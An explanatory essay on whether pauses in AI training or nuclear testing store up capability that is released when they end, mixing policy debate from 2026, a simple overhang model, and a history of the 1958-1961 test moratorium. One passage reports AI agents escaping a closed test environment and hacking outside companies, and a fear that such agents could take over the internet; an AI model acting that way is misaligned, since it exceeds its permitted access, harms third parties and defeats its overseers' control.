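# Do technology moratoria build latent capability that is released when they end?

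## What a moratorium is and what could build up during one

A moratorium is an agreed or declared halt to an activity. The halt is meant to be temporary or has no fixed legal force. It rarely stops all the work that the activity depends on. Scientists keep thinking about the problem and factories keep producing materials, so the people who restart may have more to work with than when they stopped. Progress could then be faster than before the halt, and the moratorium would have delayed an advance but compressed it into a shorter time.

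On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a nuclear device in the atmosphere, ending a test moratorium that it, the United States and Britain had observed since late 1958. The largest burst of nuclear testing up to then followed. In 2026 many of the people who build the most advanced AI systems began to call for a way to slow their own work, but no one has yet halted AI training across the industry. The nuclear moratorium is useful for examining whether capability builds up during a pause and is released afterward, because rival powers stopped testing and later resumed.

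### The terms

Resumption is the restart of the halted activity, whether agreed, announced or sudden. The Soviet nuclear test of 1 September 1961 was a resumption. Latent capability is capability that an actor does not yet have but could reach quickly once a restriction ends, because it already has the inputs. For example, a weapons laboratory has latent capability if it has a finished warhead design and the plutonium to build it, but no permission to test.

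An overhang is the gap between what an actor has built and what it could quickly build with inputs it already holds. For that laboratory, it is the gap between the weapons it has now and those it could have some months after the ban ends. In AI, overhangs come from two main kinds of input. A compute overhang comes from chips and data centers that nobody has used for the largest training run they could support. For example, a company might double its data centers during a two-year pause and train nothing on them. An algorithmic overhang comes from better training methods that researchers know but have not applied at full scale. For example, they might find a method that halves the computing a model needs but try it only on small models.

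Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company comes out of a pause with four times as many chips, and with methods that get the same result from a third of the computing, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. Moderate overhangs in hardware and algorithms can therefore combine into a large one.

Catch-up is progress after a halt that is faster than the old trend and so recovers some or all of the progress missed. If a capability score used to rise by 10 points a year, stood still for a year and then rose by 15 the next, the field has recovered half of the missed year. A rise of 10 would mean no catch-up and a lasting delay of one year. A rise of 20 would return the score to its old trend, with two years of change in one. Breakout is when one party moves rapidly from complying with a restriction to having the restricted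 capability. For example, a state that has signed a training ban might start a huge run in a data center that it had declared to inspectors as a customer service site.

The AI literature also uses "overhang" in other senses. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone writes the software. The entry *Computing Overhang* on the forum LessWrong emphasizes new algorithms that use existing machines far more efficiently. Neither definition involves a halt. A contributor to the discussion *Taboo “compute overhang”* proposed splitting the term by whether the surplus exists before or after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, arrives. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023) describes the version that matters for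 a moratorium, in which a policy bans all progress in AI capabilities for five years, hardware keeps improving, and then the ban ends completely.

A newer name for this buildup is "dry tinder", from Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a July 2026 critique of a proposed deal between the United States and China. The deal would pause software progress from about 2030 while the stock of compute grew roughly a hundredfold by 2033. The concern is that the deal would then collapse and an intelligence explosion would follow, with AI systems rapidly raising AI capability by doing the research themselves. The deal's designers estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes such an explosion about five times faster, so a hundredfold increase would make it about 25 times faster. That figure depends entirely on the estimated ratio, which nobody has been able to observe.

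### What a nuclear test is for and what a training run is for

A nuclear test is an experiment in which engineers explode a device, measure what it did and compare the result with their calculations. They test to check that a design works and to learn things that calculation alone could not settle. The test uses up a weapon and produces none. A state can also build and store bombs of a design it has never tested. The uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 was the first of its design to be exploded.

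In a training run, a company passes an enormous quantity of data through thousands of chips, often for weeks or months, to adjust the numbers that make up the model until it performs well. Even with excellent plans and plenty of chips waiting, a company has no model without a training run.

A state under a test ban can therefore still manufacture weapons, though with less confidence in new ones. A training ban is stricter while it lasts, because it leaves a company with no new models. It could also end more abruptly, because a company that finishes a training run can copy the model onto as many chips as it has, while a state needs years after a successful test to manufacture and deploy the weapon.

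The parallel is also loose because a ban on only large AI training runs would still let researchers learn from small ones. They constantly train small models to test ideas before spending money on a large run, and these small runs serve much the same purpose as a nuclear test.

Training also has stages, including pretraining, in which a model learns to predict data it has not seen, and reinforcement learning, in which it practices tasks and receives a grade. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that predicted unseen data about equally well, GPT-4o, with a capability score of 127, and o3, with a score of 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which a halt on pretraining alone would not have covered.

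### The act, the research and the stock

A halt can have different effects on the visible act (the explosion, the training run), the research behind it, and the stock of physical inputs. The nuclear moratorium covered explosions, but weapons laboratories kept designing weapons, and plants kept producing plutonium and enriched uranium.

A pause in AI could reach further into research, because AI research itself runs on chips. *How to pace the US frontier*, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes a rule that would require companies to spend all their computing power on inference for outside customers, which means running existing models for people who pay to use them. This would stop frontier training and every experiment that needs a company's own chips. The group sees two gaps in the rule: companies could generate training data before the pause and save it for later,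 and human engineers would keep making inference more efficient. The rule also wouldn't limit how many chips companies own. Chips that serve customers earn money, so companies would still have a reason to buy more, and they could use the same chips for training as soon as the rule lapsed.

Milder rules have the same feature. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that cuts the share of its compute used for research on new capabilities from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share used to serve customers from 19 to 51 percent. The idle share stays at 7 percent, so nearly all the machines keep running, and the company could switch them back to their earlier uses.

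A moratorium that limits only the activity itself may even push effort into research. Lorica reports that Anthropic has raised this objection to a cap on pretraining, since laboratories would try to get more out of reinforcement learning and could use the wait to find better ways to train. Forethought instead leans toward banning the construction of new data centers and chip factories at first, while letting software advance slowly. Less latent capability would then build up, but capability would grow through changes in software, which Forethought considers probably less safe.

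### The slowdown debate of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier AI companies, the few that build the most capable models, published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* said that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing alone. Its one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development. More than 1,200 people signed within a day, and the total later reached 1,386, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several of Anthropic's founders. An early count by Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open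 Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, found that 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind had signed.

The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. After talking to them, the policy analyst Peter Wildeford said many "don't want a pause" but do want the option of one, Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

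In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further than the letter. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must actually slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wrote that AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the internet. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now,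 he argued, even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. A pause stops progress for a time, while pacing makes it slower than it would otherwise be. The AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a given level of capability appear in a given jurisdiction. Progress could still be fast under pacing. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the letter, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "much faster than even today's rate", in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

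A pause has an end date, when whatever has built up becomes usable. Pacing lets companies use some of their new chips and methods along the way, so less should build up. But a pacing rule that limits only one input leaves the others free to grow, and governments can abandon a pacing rule as suddenly as a pause.

### Who disagrees, and about what

Some critics think pacing is too weak. AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued in August that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier company, and that each person or company that stopped would make it easier for others to stop. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a pause in a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoting their companies' earlier promises to stop if the danger grew too great. Mowshowitz, who reports both appeals, did not yet agree with Irving but was less sure of his disagreement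 than he had been two weeks before.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI's role in improving AI. Anthropic has also delayed one pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues instead that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

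Others doubt the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed rules for the industry. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, observes that a coordinated slowdown could also relieve companies that must pay for one research cycle after another, but finds no public evidence that cost prompted the calls for one. Finances do affect what would build up during a slowdown, because a company that slows to save money may buy fewer chips, while one that moves its budget from research to serving customers may buy just as many.

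Governments are also divided. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three US state AI safety laws urged the companies to pace development together. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying it would let China catch up. Amodei's September essay had also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Beijing described the appeals as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", and the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. By late November, the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. He also noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended measures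 like Anthropic's embedded evaluators for the whole industry.

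## The theoretical case for and against a jump after a pause

The idea that a pause builds up capability that is released when it ends is older than the slowdown debate of 2026. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Some opponents argued that this would create a compute overhang.

### The argument as people made it in 2023

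The AI researcher Nora Belrose set out a detailed version of the argument that September. Most pause proposals left hardware research alone, since chips have many uses besides AI. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, hardware would improve 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. If governments then ended the pause all at once, companies could put the whole gain into training immediately. Belrose thought a gradual exit would only partly solve the problem, because the computing power companies could legally use would still grow faster than without a pause. She also doubted that politics would produce a careful exit schedule.

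Belrose objected to a jump because she thought alignment researchers make progress by building a system, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it, and a sudden jump leaves little time for that. She attributed almost all of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to such jumps. A critic in the same debate answered that advocates wanted a stopgap while governments negotiated lasting rules, and that nobody was proposing to stop for a while and then remove every limit. Belrose replied that the negotiations could fail, which would leave the world with the temporary pause she was warning about.

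Another 2023 essay, on the possibility of an indefinite pause, argued that the same worry could make a pause permanent. If capabilities would jump almost overnight when the pause ended, and jump further the longer it had lasted, governments would foresee this and might keep extending the pause or lift it very slowly. The essay gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no predictable end date.

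Sam Altman had already used the idea in February 2023 as a reason to start sooner. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is better than a sudden one. He claimed that shorter timelines would probably bring a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang" (reprinted in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*). Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. If the first AGI arrives while chips are scarce, it may need a large share of them just to run. Ten years later, it might run on a small cluster, and its developer could quickly start thousands of copies.

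Commenters in that discussion disagreed about whether this follows. One pointed out that companies in 2023 were far from using as much compute as they could, so an AGI arriving soon could still expand onto much more. Another distinguished ten years of continuous research from a ten-year halt after which everyone builds AGI almost at once. Altman's claim fits a halt better than slow, steady work, because researchers who keep working can use new hardware as it arrives.

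Critics also questioned Altman's sincerity. Lovely's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* pointed to his efforts to expand the supply of AI chips, which would add to the overhang he had warned about. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book against building superhuman AI, repeats that charge and argues that racing ahead would not remove two kinds of overhang. An AI that needs much of the world's computing power might still be able to invent algorithms and chips that need far less. And if training takes more hardware than running the finished model, the end of training frees a large stock of chips for running copies.

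### A model of the stored jump

A small model makes it easier to see what each side is assuming. Let h be the yearly growth of hardware and a the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency, both on a logarithmic scale. On that scale the two rates add, so effective compute grows each year by

g = h + a.

A pause lasts P years. During it, the effective compute behind the best trained model stays fixed. Hardware keeps growing at a share s of its old rate, and algorithms keep improving at a share r of theirs. By the end, companies hold unused growth of

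J = P(s·h + r·a).

This is the stored jump. Companies take T years to turn it into trained models, and ordinary progress continues meanwhile, so growth is g + J/T for T years and then returns to g. Without the pause, effective compute would have risen by g(P + T) by the end of that conversion. With the pause, it rises by gT + J. The shortfall is gP − J, which at the old rate of progress amounts to a lasting delay of

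P − J/g years.

| What keeps growing during the pause | Stored jump | Growth during the conversion | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (s = r = 1) | gP | g(1 + P/T) | none |
| Nothing (s = r = 0) | 0 | g | P |
| Hardware only (s = 1, r = 0) | hP | g + hP/T | P·a/g |
| Algorithms only (s = 0, r = 1) | aP | g + aP/T | P·h/g |

Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, with hardware and algorithms contributing equally on the logarithmic scale, and that only hardware keeps growing during a two-year pause. The stored jump is then an extra factor of ten. T, the time companies need to use it, affects how fast effective compute grows after the pause but not the lasting delay. If T is a year, effective compute grows a hundredfold in that year, and the field ends up one year behind its old schedule. If T is three months, growth during those months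 is five times as fast as before the pause on the logarithmic scale, and the field still ends up one year behind.

If s and r are at most 1, J cannot exceed gP. Effective compute may return to the old trend but cannot rise above it during or after the conversion. So in this model a pause can make progress faster for a time, but it never makes AI more capable on a given date than it would have been without the pause.

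The model leaves out some progress that would happen during a pause. Belrose noted that existing AI models get better as hardware improves, because it becomes cheaper to have them try many answers and check their own work. Any capability gained this way during the pause makes the jump afterward smaller.

### How much would build up

The essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (August 2023) argues that a pause would slow nearly every input to AI progress. If AI companies can't train larger models, they have less reason to buy chips. Chipmakers then invest less in new designs and factories, fewer people enter the field, and less money goes into the tools that large training runs need. In the model, s and r both fall. The essay cites the 2023 chip shortage as evidence. The main manufacturer had expanded cautiously even during a boom, and would presumably be more cautious if its largest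 customers cut back.

Commenters replied that chipmakers also sell to gamers, and that demand for running existing models would keep rising. One thought that investment in hardware research would take a few years to fall, and that few people would avoid the field unless they expected a pause of five years or more. Another calculated that hardware and algorithms would each improve 64-fold during a three-year pause, so a training run of equal cost would be 4,096 times as large. If spending also doubled each year, the run would be about 32,000 times as large.

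That estimate is far too high if Belrose's figures are right. One doubling every two and a half years gives a hardware gain of only about 2.3-fold in three years. The commenter reached 64-fold by assuming three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last. The commenter also assumed that every input would grow at full speed, in which case the same 32,000-fold increase would have happened over the three years without a pause.

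Another commenter accepted the essay's reasoning for a pause on all AI research, but thought a limit on only the largest training runs would leave about 90 percent of the overhang problem in place. Later events have strengthened the second point. Thompson (2026) writes in *Frontier Overhangs* that AI agents use so much computing power that the world needs all the capacity now under construction. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the same change from surplus to shortage. With demand that strong, s would stay close to 1 through a training pause.

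Thompson also claims that rapid model improvement has created overhangs, meaning business problems for the leading companies, and that slowing down would reduce them. This claim is compatible with a training pause that leaves a growing stock of chips, even though it sounds like the opposite of Belrose's.

History gives some reason to expect a small effect, since Heninger looked for overhangs in other technologies and found none. A commenter at AI Impacts replied that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, which a halt would stop. Progress in AI might be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not companies train frontier models.

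### How quickly companies could use it

Zach Stein-Perlman laid out the main points of disagreement in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* in 2023. He argues that an overhang matters only if the limit ends suddenly or companies evade it, and if they can then largely catch up. If a limit holds permanently, the built-up capability goes unused. A limit could end suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a rival country's progress alarms the government.

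Stein-Perlman thought that a company resuming training would partly catch up to the previous trend, but he did not know how much. One way to narrow this down is to estimate how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same amount of compute in 2018 would have been. The weaker that model would have been, the more catching up depends on better methods in addition to more chips.

Companies also learn from each training run. Stein-Perlman expected a run of 10^28 operations to go better if the company had completed a 10^27-operation run a year earlier. Good models also lead to further progress by speeding up research, earning money, and attracting investors and staff. A company that pauses loses some of these benefits, which makes a full return to trend less likely.

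The case for a jump also depends on whether money or the practical difficulty of using many chips limits the size of the largest run. If a company can turn money into useful compute whenever it likes, cheaper chips let it train a much larger model as soon as the pause ends. But if it would waste most of its money by attempting a run far larger than any before, it has to work up in stages, so T is long and the jump is spread out.

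Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives reasons to expect companies to scale up in stages. Larger projects take longer to go from planning to finished product. Investors also face uncertain returns, so they tend to pay for one step and see how the product sells before deciding on the next. But a company that built data centers throughout a pause would have finished part of that work before training resumed.

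The essay on overhang risk adds that much of the remaining work has to happen in sequence, so using up an overhang could take nearly as long as the same progress would have taken without a pause. It argues that an overhang would greatly reduce the time researchers have with advanced models only if companies could use it up within months, or perhaps a year.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) suggests that the longer a pause lasts, the faster a follower could catch up with a leader. In its model, compute keeps growing during the pause. The catch-up time starts at an assumed 12 months and falls to 5.7 months after both developers have complied for 24 months. Doubling the assumed length of a full-speed takeoff from 18 to 36 months barely changes the result. Unlike T, the catch-up time measures how fast one developer closes a gap with another. But the result implies that a party that broke a long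 pause could overtake its rival sooner than one that broke a short pause.

### What would push capability above the old trend

For the stored jump to carry effective compute past the old trend, J has to be larger than gP. That requires

r > 1 + (1 − s)·h/a.

If hardware keeps growing at its full rate, any speedup in algorithms makes overall progress faster than before the pause. If hardware growth falls by half, and hardware and algorithms had been contributing equally, algorithms would have to improve more than one and a half times as fast as before to have that effect.

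Capabilities could jump after a pause if the pause moves effort from training into algorithms. Stein-Perlman doubted that people who scale up training runs could easily switch to algorithmic research, or that a shortage of money was holding that research back. He asked why companies hadn't already found better algorithms if they could have. A commenter answered that researchers who expect twice as much compute next year look for different improvements than those who expect no more. Some methods discovered under a limit might also work well at a larger scale once the limit ends.

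AI systems now do some of this research, and a company can reassign them more easily than people. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI was running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began tracking the figure in January 2025. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed human help along the way. If a pause still allowed research, a company could assign more of its agents to work on algorithms, as long as it had chips for their experiments.

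New competitors could also raise the rate of progress after a pause. While the leaders are paused, other companies have time to learn what the leaders know and prepare to compete. Forethought similarly argues that, under the US–China deal it criticizes, more companies and countries would acquire enough compute and software over the years to start an intelligence explosion. With more developers at work when the pause ends, progress might settle at a faster rate than before the pause.

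A race at resumption could do the same. Companies that fear being overtaken may spend more than planned and cut back on testing. If they only use the stored jump faster, T gets shorter and effective compute still stops at the old trend. But if the race keeps growth at a higher rate, g′, effective compute crosses the old trend (gP − J)/(g′ − g) years after the conversion ends. For example, if a field is one year behind and grows 25 percent faster than before, its effective compute would cross the old trend after four years.

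The simple model also treats g as constant, but if AI systems do research, g may depend on how much compute they have. Forethought considers a world where a shortage of compute would normally have prevented an intelligence explosion. If the deal collapsed, the chips stockpiled under it could make one possible. Progress would then be faster than it would ever have been without the pause.

### Why speed could matter when the level is no higher

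People who worry about overhangs may think that reaching the same level of capability faster is more dangerous, even if a pause doesn't make AI more capable than it would otherwise have been. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes between state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, and step risk, which comes from moving to a new condition. Toby Ord calls the second kind transition risk, as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes. For example, a criminal misusing a model that is already on sale is a state risk, while a new model behaving dangerously in a way the old tests cannot detect is a step risk.

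Whether faster progress increases the total danger depends on how the danger in each month grows with speed. Suppose the monthly danger is proportional to v^n, where v is the speed of progress. Crossing a range of capability X takes time X/v, so the total danger along the way is proportional to X·v^(n−1). If n is 0, the danger depends only on time, and going faster reduces the total. If n is 1, speed makes no difference, because the extra danger each month offsets the shorter time. If n is 2, going twice as fast doubles the total danger. The overhang argument holds only if n is greater than 1, at least for the risks that matter most.

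*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) analyzes the case where step risk is proportional to speed. During a pause, the world stays exposed to any state risk from the existing model. Compute keeps growing, so after the pause the company passes through the later levels faster and the world spends less time at each. If no one learns anything about safety during the pause, the added exposure and the later reduction cancel for a pause that starts at month 12.8 of the modeled development. An earlier pause lowers the total risk, and a later one raises it. But if step risk rises faster than speed does, the faster progress after the pause could add risk.

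Faster AI progress may be more dangerous because it leaves less time for safety work. Researchers need time to study each new model, and they may want to use one generation of AI to help align the next. Governments usually need to see a problem before they write rules for it. If new models arrive faster than people can respond, problems from one may still be unsolved when the next appears. No one has measured how quickly the danger would grow, so this argument rests on judgment.

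In Forethought's critique, how much danger a jump adds depends on the starting risk. If an intelligence explosion already had a 99 percent chance of killing everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly raise that risk. If the risk was 10 percent because a compute shortage would have kept progress slow, a stockpile that removed the shortage could raise it a lot.

### What the delay is worth

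*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to give the strongest version of Altman's case, though its authors do not fully accept it. The argument is that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then study very powerful systems directly. It can therefore make sense to reach advanced AI sooner if that gives researchers more time with it before it becomes dangerous.

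In the model, a pause adds P years at the current level, but the faster progress afterward removes J/g years at higher levels. If a year at the higher levels is worth w times as much as a year now, the pause is worthwhile only when P is greater than w·J/g. Suppose that only hardware keeps growing during the pause and that it contributes half of normal progress. A six-month pause then removes three months later on, the same trade that one commenter on the essay estimated. This pause is worthwhile if time later is worth less than twice as much as time now. Another commenter estimated that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research as time beforehand. At that ratio, a pause would be worthwhile only if less than a tenth of normal progress built up during it.

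Stein-Perlman agreed that time is especially valuable when dangerous capabilities are close, so two years of progress in one leap could be worse than the same progress spread over two years. In his reply to Belrose, he still said he would accept a small overhang in exchange for a moderate delay. He was more pessimistic about alignment than she was, and more confident that research on current models would help with later ones. The essay on overhang risk gives a simpler reason to value the delay. If superhuman AI would otherwise have arrived during the pause, everyone gains time they would not have had.

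Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers the question from the standpoint of people alive today, who could benefit from advanced AI but will die of other causes if it takes too long. Under many of the assumptions it tests, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. It also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Bostrom's models include progress on safety during the pause, while the 12.8-month result assumes nobody learns anything, so that result does not by itself make a late pause unwise.

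The disagreement continued into late 2026. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume in a worse position. He thinks pacing avoids this by spreading progress out. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, since researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with confidence how to align superhuman AI. If inputs keep growing at the same rates, a pause five times as long stores a jump five times as large. A pause of many years would therefore need much stricter limits on chips and algorithms than a short one to keep the jump equally small.

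## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 and how it collapsed

The fullest record of what each side did during the nuclear moratorium is American. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) describes the period from inside the test program. William Ogle worked on American nuclear tests from the first explosion in 1945 until his death in 1984, led the test division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and interviewed more than 70 participants for the book. The US government commissioned it as background for anyone who might again have to restart testing quickly. John Foster, who wrote the foreword, had urged President Kennedy to resume testing in the summer of 1961. Neither man was a neutral judge of how much harm the halt did. American officials also knew much less about Soviet preparations than about their own.

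### The halt of 1958

The Soviet Union, which had called for a test ban since the mid-1950s, was the first to stop testing, announcing its halt at the end of March 1958. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), people around the world had grown afraid of radioactive fallout, and the announcement put Washington under great political pressure. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

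On 22 August, the day after the scientists finished, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for one year from 31 October, when treaty talks would begin. He said he might extend the suspension year by year if the talks went well. A week later Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted the date for the talks but not the moratorium.

All three nuclear powers used the remaining weeks to test. The United States kept going until 30 October. The Soviet Union ended its pause in late September with two very large explosions and continued until 3 November, three days after the talks opened. General Alfred Starbird, who ran the weapons division of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency in charge of the American laboratories, recommended that the United States resume at once if the Soviets tested again. They did not, and the halt held. It rested on separate declarations rather than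 a treaty, and no inspector had the right to look for violations.

### Talks without a treaty

The negotiators in Geneva spent much of their time on inspection. An earthquake and an underground explosion can look alike on a seismometer, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over these visits and wanted each country to staff the control posts on its own territory.

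New data then made underground tests look harder to detect. After studying their last underground tests of 1958, American experts concluded that the proposed network might miss explosions of up to 20 kilotons. In January 1959, Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would produce only about 1/300 of the expected seismic signal. Burr and Montford write that the Americans were wrong to think the Geneva scientists had badly understated the difficulty of telling explosions from earthquakes. At the time, however, the new information hardened the American position.

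In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed starting with a ban on atmospheric tests alone, and Khrushchev refused. In August Eisenhower extended the American suspension to the end of the year. Britain promised not to test as long as the talks had some prospect of success, and the Soviet Union promised not to test unless the Western powers did.

On 29 December 1959 Eisenhower let the American commitment expire. He said the United States was free to resume testing but would announce its intention first, and that it would continue weapons research and laboratory experiments. Khrushchev repeated the Soviet pledge the next day. The United States was therefore committed only to giving notice before it resumed testing during the last 20 months of the moratorium.

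France exploded its first nuclear device in the Sahara in February 1960 and tested twice more that year. It had not joined any of the declarations, but it was an American ally. Soviet negotiators later accused the United States and Britain of prolonging the talks to give France time to test, and hinted that France was testing on their behalf.

The talks still came fairly close to success that spring. In February the United States proposed to ban every kind of test that inspectors could detect, and to exempt underground explosions below a seismic magnitude of 4.75. American experts equated that magnitude with about 19 kilotons, and the Soviets with about 5. The Soviet Union accepted the idea on condition that everyone also suspended the smaller tests. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed in March, provided that the suspension had a fixed length. The leaders were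 to settle that length and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of an agreement disappeared. By October, the AEC's representative in Geneva was reporting that the negotiators were only "treading water".

### Laboratory work during the halt

The American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, assumed that testing would eventually resume and worried mainly about maintaining their skills until then.

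The halt helped some groups at Los Alamos. The lab's radiochemists, who analyze debris to work out how a bomb performed, had a large backlog of samples, some from foreign tests. Another group used the time to improve its theory of how fireballs expand, to explain why two methods of measuring a bomb's yield had given different results.

Other groups weakened. Los Alamos split up the specialists who measured how a chain reaction develops, and Ogle thought the laboratory was for some time in serious danger of losing the ability to make those measurements. Another group had made very detailed measurements inside thermonuclear devices. Its morale was very poor by the end of the moratorium because theorists could not yet use such measurements in their calculations.

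The moratorium moved effort from testing into research, but the extra research did not make up for the missing tests. In January 1961 Harold Brown, then Livermore's director, wrote that more elaborate calculations and some experiments had partly substituted for tests. Designers had made real and important progress, he thought, but considerably less than they would have made with testing. A laboratory statement from that March describes an effort to put the results of all earlier tests on a common basis, so that designers could predict more confidently how a new weapon would behave. It adds that the military's continued requests for new weapons had materially increased theoretical and experimental work.

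The laboratories also ran experiments too small to count as nuclear tests. Los Alamos set off small charges of ordinary explosive to learn how to collect samples underground. Another project checked Latter's calculation by firing up to 1,000 pounds of explosive inside cavities in salt and comparing the signal with that of a buried charge. Officials also debated how large a nuclear reaction had to be to count as a test. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought the limit should be no higher than the equivalent of about ten pounds of explosive. He argued that if the Americans claimed a right to explosions measured in tons, the Soviets would see this as a cover for developing battlefield weapons.

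In May 1961 Los Alamos had latent capability in the form of five devices on the shelf. Bradbury wrote that the laboratory could test them about two weeks apart, and that only a lack of suitable sites and equipment prevented it.

### How American readiness decayed

A finished device is of little use without people and a place to test it. The United States had two proving grounds, in Nevada and at Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll where it tested its larger weapons. During the moratorium, it stopped maintaining the Eniwetok site for testing.

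By April 1959 the AEC, the Defense Department, the State Department and the White House all expected that any future tests would be underground or in outer space. The decision makers expected public fear to lead to a ban, but Ogle could not find any who believed that fallout from further atmospheric tests would be a serious hazard. Eisenhower also wanted to cut the federal budget, and an idle proving ground was an easy place to save money.

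The military task force that ran the Pacific tests had about 1,000 people at Eniwetok at the start of 1959 and about 20 by mid-December. In August 1959 it disbanded its scientific group, which had organized the technical side of overseas tests for more than ten years. Ogle thought disbanding the group was possibly the most damaging single decision of the moratorium. The group had linked the laboratories to the military, and without it the planners no longer knew what the experimenters needed. Late in 1959, Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates ordered all preparations for nuclear tests to end as of 1 January 1960. The AEC handed Eniwetok to a missile range in July 1960. By early 1961 only two officers remained at the task force's headquarters.

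Nevada did much better because other programs paid for the same skills. Project Rover was developing a nuclear rocket engine, and Project Plowshare planned to use nuclear explosions to dig harbors and extract oil. Project Vela was studying how to detect secret tests. These programs gave engineers, radiation safety crews and contractors a reason to stay. An Air Force squadron that flew through radioactive clouds to collect samples survived partly because Rover needed it. By the end of the moratorium, Nevada had eight or ten underground sites that could take a full-scale nuclear explosion. Ogle complained mainly that the money had gone into tunnels, while weapons development needed vertical holes.

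Livermore and Los Alamos disagreed about how much to prepare for renewed testing. Livermore constantly pressed for more construction. In March 1960, Bradbury proposed that Los Alamos work as though no tests were coming and change direction if the president ordered them. He guessed that this might delay resumption by only ten days, and that the laboratory would have a far more sensible program in the meantime.

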